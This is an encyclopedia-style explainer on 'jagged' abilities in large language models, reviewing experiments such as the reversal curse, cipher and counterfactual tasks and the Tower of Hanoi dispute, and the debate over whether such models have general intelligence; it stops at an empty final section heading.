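# Jagged abilities and general intelligence in large language models

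## What "jagged" means and what would count as general intelligence

In artificial intelligence (AI), jaggedness is a pattern in which a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that people find about as hard or easier. The pattern is most familiar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2026 such models produced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the best-known problems in mathematics. That November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that several leading models, shown a picture of coffee mugs, fail to count the ones with no steam rising from them. Researchers disagree about whether a system with such a profile can have general intelligence, meaning broad, flexible mental ability, partly because they use "jagged" and "general intelligence"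 in different ways.

A large language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to give useful answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with human-level general intelligence.

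### The consulting experiment and Karpathy's post

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" to the subject in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of office work released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. They worked with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Professionals at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' ordinary work. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt writing. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, June 2023.

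About half of the consultants (385) developed and pitched a new product through 18 tasks involving ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The other 373 consultants worked on a brand strategy case that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Solving it meant reconciling figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, and GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial hint. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 19%, but that is the gap in percentage points; the relative loss is about 23%.) The answers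 from consultants with AI nonetheless scored higher for coherence.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because it does not follow people's sense of what is hard. Their experiment measured people working with a model, so some of the lost accuracy came from consultants trusting a wrong analysis. Because the researchers chose the brand strategy case for its difficulty to GPT-4, the result shows that such tasks existed, but not how common they were. It also does not show where the frontier is today, since the model dates from 2023.

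Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post of 25 July 2024. He observed that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. They also made senseless moves at noughts and crosses. ChatGPT counted two r's in "barrier", which has three (an error related to tokenization). Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlap. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, pointed out the earlier phrase within three minutes, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. In *Phrase*, O'Toole (2026), who collected the exchange for a mailing list on word origins, thinks the consulting study was probably the inspiration.

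Karpathy did not consider these failures fundamental and expected more work on training to remove them, particularly work on models' knowledge of their own limits. By April 2026, many of the weaknesses from 2024 had gone, according to *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026). The examples were also anecdotes. One wrong answer about 9.11 does not show whether the model always gets such comparisons wrong or only did so that time.

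### Unevenness and unreliability

That ambiguity runs through much of the later writing. In the strict sense, jaggedness is uneven ability across tasks, so that a model can do one thing but not another. Unreliability is getting the same kind of task right at one time and wrong at another, for example after a harmless rewording. Many authors call both jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from both "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error across tasks and answers that flip with small changes in phrasing or formatting. Mollick, writing of "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025), described models that were superhuman in some areas and also "unreliable enough that human expertise is often needed". *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) tabulates several still wider uses, including one about large differences in behavior that follow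 from small differences in a model's specification.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures the two separately. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they solved every family at least once when given four chances. When a model had to succeed every time, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and Rojas (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

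Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors all fell on the same few families, it would score 97% whether it had to succeed in one of four attempts or in all four. If its errors fell at random, it would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and would almost never miss all four. The reported results are much closer to the random case, so the best models' failures on these items look more like slips than inability, although a model that always failed one variant in a family and passed the other three would produce a similar result. The errors were also uneven across tasks, with 73% of them in visual perception.

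The difference between unreliability and consistent failure matters because an argument about one may not hold for the other. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes much of its unreliability, but does not help with a task it always fails. If a model answers correctly on some tries, a critic who infers from one wrong answer that it lacks the ability has to explain the correct ones. Defenders of the model cannot raise this objection when it fails every time.

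"Simple" in this literature means simple for people. Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts partly for "Shock Value", or how surprising a failure would be, which depends on what people expect of one another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" and measure it against human scores. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores), then cap the result so that extreme values do not dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In their illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50.

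Two tasks are too few to describe a model, and the comparison groups differed because the mathematics baseline came from experts. The definition still has useful implications. People's abilities are uneven too, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, so a model with the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. A program that was equally far below people at everything would also count as smooth. The index therefore does not measure how capable a system is, and a very capable system could still have a high index.

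### Four standards of general intelligence

What a jagged profile implies depends on what general intelligence requires, and the people who argue about it use at least four standards.

The most permissive standard for general intelligence requires only enough breadth and depth. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. OpenAI's definition similarly requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Because both definitions use the word "most", a system can have gaps and still qualify, depending on how many there are and how much they cover. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and judged it "almost" AGI. Its remaining gaps were no longer simple errors. When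 Mollick had it recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect the problem. Mollick was unsure whether the cause was a difference in taste, a vague request or a weakness in the AI.

How large a gap in ability looks also depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes a system that reproduced twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years, but could not email the original researchers for unpublished data. Sending those emails is a tiny part of the work, but a person still has to be involved to finish the job.

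Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, applies a stricter standard, under which an AGI has no serious gaps and performs consistently. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes the definition as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO* recounts his example of a version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, yet could still make mistakes in high school mathematics. Analytics India Magazine reported that Hassabis said of such mistakes in a 2025 interview, "That shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". According to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, he said in February 2026 that models make simple errors when a question is phrased differently, and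 that a truly general intelligence would not be so uneven. These remarks do not separate uneven ability across tasks from unreliable performance on the same task, but either counts against a system under this standard.

Hassabis's forecast for AGI has since changed more than his standard for it. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which he expected AGI within two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, he still requires the full range of human cognition, as well as original thought. One test he has proposed is to give a system only the science known before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's results of 1905. On consistency, 24matins cites an April 2026 talk in which he again described systems that solve a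 hard mathematical problem and then make mistakes in elementary logic.

Morris and colleagues offer a graded version of this idea. A system's weaker abilities set its level of general intelligence, and its stronger ones can't raise it. A system can therefore be jagged and still count as generally intelligent if its weaker abilities are adequate. Hassabis's wording is more demanding because it includes the highest creativity of scientists and artists, and no one person has every ability on that list.

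In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a given task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. He measures efficiency relative to the knowledge the system started with, the amount of experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. He makes the distinction because developers can raise performance on almost any task they choose with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the score then reflects their effort as much as any ability of the system to learn. The standard example is a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else.

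On Chollet's view, then, a jagged profile is evidence about intelligence, not part of its definition. A model that is strong where developers gave it a lot of practice and weak just outside those areas probably acquired its skills piecemeal. But a gap may only mean that the model has never encountered that kind of task, just as an able person who has never seen a musical score can't read one. Filling the gaps wouldn't prove general intelligence either, because developers might have filled them one at a time. In April 2026, Metz reported Chollet's conclusion that AI "does not have general intelligence" and has "a lot of different skills". Chollet tries to measure this difference with his ARC-AGI puzzle tests.

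Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older, more technical sense, to mean what scores on many different mental tests have in common. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a single general factor lay behind the correlations. In his post, Karpathy appeals to a similar idea when he contrasts models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

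Spearman's kind of correlation describes a population, however, so it can't be found in a single test-taker's scores. To apply the standard to AI, researchers have to test many models and ask whether those that are better at one ability are also better at the rest. Abilities could correlate in this way even if every model were jagged by human measures. If each of ten models were better than the last at both proving theorems and counting objects in pictures, but all of them counted far worse than humans, their scores would correlate strongly and all ten would still fail at something a child can do. Karpathy's remark about growth from birth to adulthood makes a further claim about how abilities develop within one person, which correlations among people of the same age do not establish.

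## Finding out why a model fails a simple task

The cause of a failure determines what we can infer from it about a model's intelligence. A model may get a simple question wrong because the relevant information never reached it, because it learned the right fact in a form it could not use, or because the question had no right answer. Researchers tell such causes apart by changing one feature of the task and seeing whether the failure goes away. Most of the best-known experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Their scores are now out of date, and researchers have repeated only some of the tests on newer models.

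### Hidden letters

In 2024 chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. Before the model processes the word, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, for example "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each with an identification number. These numbers carry no information about spelling. To answer correctly, the model must have learned from other text that the tokens contain one, zero and two r's, and must then add these counts.

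Typing the word with spaces between the letters usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts the letters correctly, the original tokenization caused the error. A reasoning model can get the same benefit by spelling out the word before it counts.

A failure caused by a model's design, such as its tokenization, is weak evidence about its intelligence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare such quirks to the blind spot in human vision, which exists because of how the optic nerve leaves the eye. But tokenization does not explain every miscount. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then answered 30 again when there were 29. They attribute the second answer to 30 being much more common than 29 in ordinary text.

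### Facts stored in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot make this step. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and accepted a single correct answer. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

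The celebrity test could not establish the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its training might have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. So Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The largest version correctly answered up to 96.7% of questions that followed the order of the training sentences, and at most 0.1% of those that reversed it. On reversed questions, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

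However, models could reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt. They could therefore make the inference, but training had not stored the fact in a way that let them use it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because training on "A is B" adjusts a model's internal numbers to predict B after A, but not to predict A after B.

More training text does not necessarily fix this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens may contain many of them in one direction only. They found that also training on reversed text helped. But according to *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), the underlying problems are "far from being resolved". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a change to the training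 data raised accuracy on realistic reversed questions to 50% at best. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined two training methods that do get models to answer reversed questions, and found that the models still appeared to store each direction separately.

These later experiments tested training methods, so they do not show how often the leading models of 2026 fail in this way. The 33% figure is for GPT-4. A newer model could do much better simply because its training data stated more facts in both directions. On Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, that improvement would be weak evidence of intelligence, since a model that needs to see every fact in both directions learns less from each example than a person does. The way a model stores facts matters much less if intelligence is judged only by how many tasks the model can do.

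### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text would be influenced by how probable a text is, even in tasks where probability should not matter. They tested this with shift ciphers, in which the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader shifts it back. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

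How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, because people use it to hide jokes and spoilers. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

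Reasoning models narrowed these gaps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter. In some cases, it got rare versions right but used far more tokens. These results are also from 2024 and don't show how large the effect is in current models.

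*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) approached the same question with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. One of its 11 tasks was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. The answer in ordinary arithmetic is 62. Someone who understands carrying can work out both answers, but memorizing ordinary sums is enough only for 62.

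A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues included an easier check. For base 9, they asked which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone and suggests that the models did better in bases that were more familiar to them.

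Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and they do not conclude that models only recite. Models scored above chance on most changed tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version of a task generally did better on the changed one.

Because developers seldom disclose what data a commercial model was trained on, such studies can only estimate which tasks are rare. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch. Its only training data were a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But when given a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves, assigning the first ones probabilities above 97%, and then lost by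 choosing a tile that could not move.

The starting boards in the training data were random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the model had almost no practice at easy boards. This shows how a system can master hard cases and still fail an easy one, whereas a human learner masters the easy cases first. But this model was trained only on the puzzle. A large language model is trained on text about a great many tasks, and may be able to fill such a gap with what it has learned about related ones.

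### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether models can ignore irrelevant information in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, into templates so they could change the names and numbers. In a further version, they added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

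The extra sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, none with the distraction, generally did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models were matching questions to patterns in their training data, where solving a problem usually requires every number in it. They also found smaller drops when they changed only names and numbers. That evidence is weaker, and they concede that the drops would not be significant under a statistical test their critics prefer.

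The large drops show that the models were easily misled. It is less certain that they lacked "genuine logical reasoning", as Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize, because the same models solved more than nine in ten of the problems without the distraction, including versions with new numbers. A person who expects every number in a school problem to matter might also look for a way to use the five small kiwis, so supporting the hypothesis would require comparing the models with people who answered the same questions.

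The weakness persisted after 2024. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school math problems in Bangla and found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 handled them robustly. Neither was the strongest reasoning model of its time, and the models' lesser familiarity with Bangla may also have contributed, since it is less common than English in training text. Retesting models on the kiwi problem would now prove little, because so many articles have printed it with the answer.

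### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sometimes a model fails partly because of a flaw in the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also from Apple, gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues called this a "collapse" and suggested it might reflect a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

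The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because one must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

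| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

No model could have written out the solution for 15 disks, so a score of zero there is not evidence about reasoning. Lawsen estimates that models reach their output limit at 12 or 13 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12. But accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes up only a small part of that limit. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stop early because of the list's length, quoting one model's output that gives this reason. That would explain a correct but incomplete list, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about the 40th of 255.

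Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the method is in many textbooks, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry it out. When they put the procedure in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same point.

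Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without end.

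Accuracy can nonetheless fall to near zero because of occasional small errors. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 73% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks (0.99³¹), but only an 8% chance of completing the 255 for eight disks and almost no chance of completing the 1,023 for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a version of the puzzle with the disks relabeled at random, to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still collapsed, in a pattern consistent with a build-up of small random errors. If this explanation is right, the models could find the right move, but not reliably enough to do so hundreds of times in a row.

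Apple's other disputed puzzle involved actors and their agents crossing a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has a solution for up to five pairs and none for six or more. Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable versions and counted every failure against the models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. Those solutions are shorter, but few sequences of moves work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty.

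Shojaee and colleagues have since withdrawn the unsolvable cases, but they note that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. That result stands for those models, as does their collapse on the Tower of Hanoi well within the output limit. Apple's results still show that the reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably carry out a long procedure even when given the instructions, and also failed some short puzzles. The results do not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

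Newer models still fail, but on harder puzzles. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models could solve puzzles with three to five disks but failed completely at six or more, while GPT-5 scored 71.68% on the benchmark's hardest set of problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro, still reports that performance collapses sharply once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of.

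### Mitchell's reading and the comparison with people

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, sees a common pattern in such failures. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which shares its title with Karpathy's post, argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. An examiner who sees a student solve one word problem can reasonably assume that a remark about small kiwis won't confuse them. The same assumption about a model may be wrong, so a high benchmark score can mislead even if every answer behind it is correct.

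Mitchell suggests borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals. Their subjects can't explain themselves, so these researchers design controls to rule out simpler explanations for a success. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she draws a lesson from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse was reacting to unconscious movements by the people who questioned it, and failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Her example from AI is a program that was good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

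The experiments on ciphers and counterfactual tasks support Mitchell's case for controls. They give less support to a strong version of the claim about prediction, since Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on an ordinary task often did better on the changed version too. Even so, there were large drops in performance from the ordinary task to the changed one.

One reply is that people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Most people recite the alphabet much more slowly backwards than forwards, and few can add quickly in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people might score lower under time pressure, but expect them to manage with enough time to think and check their work. They did not test this on people. When they gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples, the gap between its scores in base 10 and in most other bases shrank but did not close.

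The later result for o1 complicates their answer. That model could write out its working and had been further trained in how to use it. It nearly eliminated the gap on several rare tasks, much as Wu and colleagues expected people to do, but the gap returned when the tasks became harder. To find out whether that also happens to people, researchers would have to give people and models the same unfamiliar tasks, with enough time to work through them.

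## Comparing a model's abilities with a person's

People's abilities are uneven too, though arguments that jaggedness counts against a model usually treat human intelligence as even and general. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and much easier for computers. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined movement and vision because survival depended on them, but did nothing comparable for chess, so a task can feel simple to people even if it requires a lot of computation.

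### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general either. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that people call him good at chess only because other people are worse. In their view, though, people do adapt very well within the range of tasks for which evolution prepared them.

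Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to this argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and under real limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple counting supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes the related point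 that a universal computer can run any other machine's program, but usually much more slowly, which could make it less intelligent.

Almost all of those rules have no pattern, though, so a learner could only memorize them case by case. If failing to learn them makes people narrow, then every possible system is narrow, and the word "general" doesn't distinguish one system from another. Generality is a more useful concept when it is relative to some set of tasks. A model's gaps within the set that people care about still count, even if people have gaps outside it.

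Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal and instead measure adaptability, which is how quickly a system learns new and useful tasks, including ones people can't do. Their standard is close to Chollet's, but they wouldn't call an adaptable system general and see no reason to measure it against people. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful. By their measure, failing to count steaming mugs matters little in itself, and it matters more whether the model could learn to count them from a few examples or would need its developers to retrain it.

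According to The Decoder, LeCun suggested in 2026 that language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Although he and Hassabis disagree about people, they partly agree about machines. Both said at Davos in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported.

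LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. A system with one can try out several plans internally before it acts, even on a task it has never practised. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that predicting tokens, or every pixel of a video, is a good way to acquire a world model, because the physical world has too much unpredictable detail. They favor systems that learn a compact description of a scene and predict how that description will change.

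They also repeat LeCun's argument that errors compound. If every token has a small chance of taking an answer off course, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. This may explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but the argument assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models can check and revise their work, and a system whose errors always accumulated could hardly have produced the Navier–Stokes proof. LeCun's claim about the physical world has more support. Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on easy prompts were in visual perception, although this does not show that a missing world model caused them.

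### The case that models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and discard requirements that individual people don't meet. As Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, they require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each, but not perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human range.

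Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

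Chen and colleagues answer common objections in the same way. Models invent facts, but people have false memories and often assert them confidently. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. For a world model, they require only an ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. LeCun requires more, because he wants predictions that a system can use to plan its actions.

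Asking no more of a model than of a person answers some objections. Almost no one can make revolutionary discoveries in physics, so a model that can't is no different from most people. But nearly every adult can count mugs, so the principle doesn't answer objections based on the failures that made jaggedness well known. To answer those, Chen and colleagues have to rely on the word "almost" in their definition, and so have to judge how many such tasks there are and how much they matter. The chess comparison works only if intelligence is a level of skill. By Chollet's standard, the faster learner is more intelligent, and would probably learn the next game faster too.

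Another difficulty is that a model's errors may not be comparable with a person's. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that they are of a completely different kind. Another commenter there points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their answers might be weak, whereas a model's errors are much harder to anticipate. Mitchell similarly argues that a model's success on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next.

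### Marcus's reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, answered Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, so high scores don't show how a model will do when conditions change. The paper cites a 2025 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

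They also argue that the same behavior can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to recognize people in photographs, even in photographs they had never seen, but few would say the pigeons reasoned about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was limited or mixed, people often withheld judgment while the models gave confident answers.

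The philosopher Tim Maudlin, on Daily Nous, takes this argument further. In principle, a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers this irrelevant to his conceptual point. Size does matter for judging real systems, because a model of limited size can't have stored the answer to every problem. The more its problems differ from anything in its training data, the less memory can explain its success, so results on unfamiliar problems are good evidence for either side.

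On this evidence, several premises of the reply are out of date. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues could point out that models had solved only isolated problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, some of which had stayed open because few people had tried them. Many mathematicians, however, had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. Models may still work mainly by recombining known techniques, but so do most mathematicians. The claim that models struggle with long tasks has also weakened, since by September 2026 the best models roughly matched skilled generalists on benchmarks of such tasks.

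Their claim that AI can do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job relies on studies from 2023. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Their observation that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks is less outdated. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions.

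Marcus's wider case rests on models being unreliable. The essay opens with an absurd AI error and describes models as brittle, sensitive to the wording of a prompt and inconsistent outside curated tests. This is less true of easy questions than it was, since the best models in Kelly and colleagues' study seldom got them wrong. An error rate of a few percent is still serious in work that nobody checks. Whether it counts against general intelligence depends partly on how often people get the same questions wrong.

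### Ten abilities and two kinds of average

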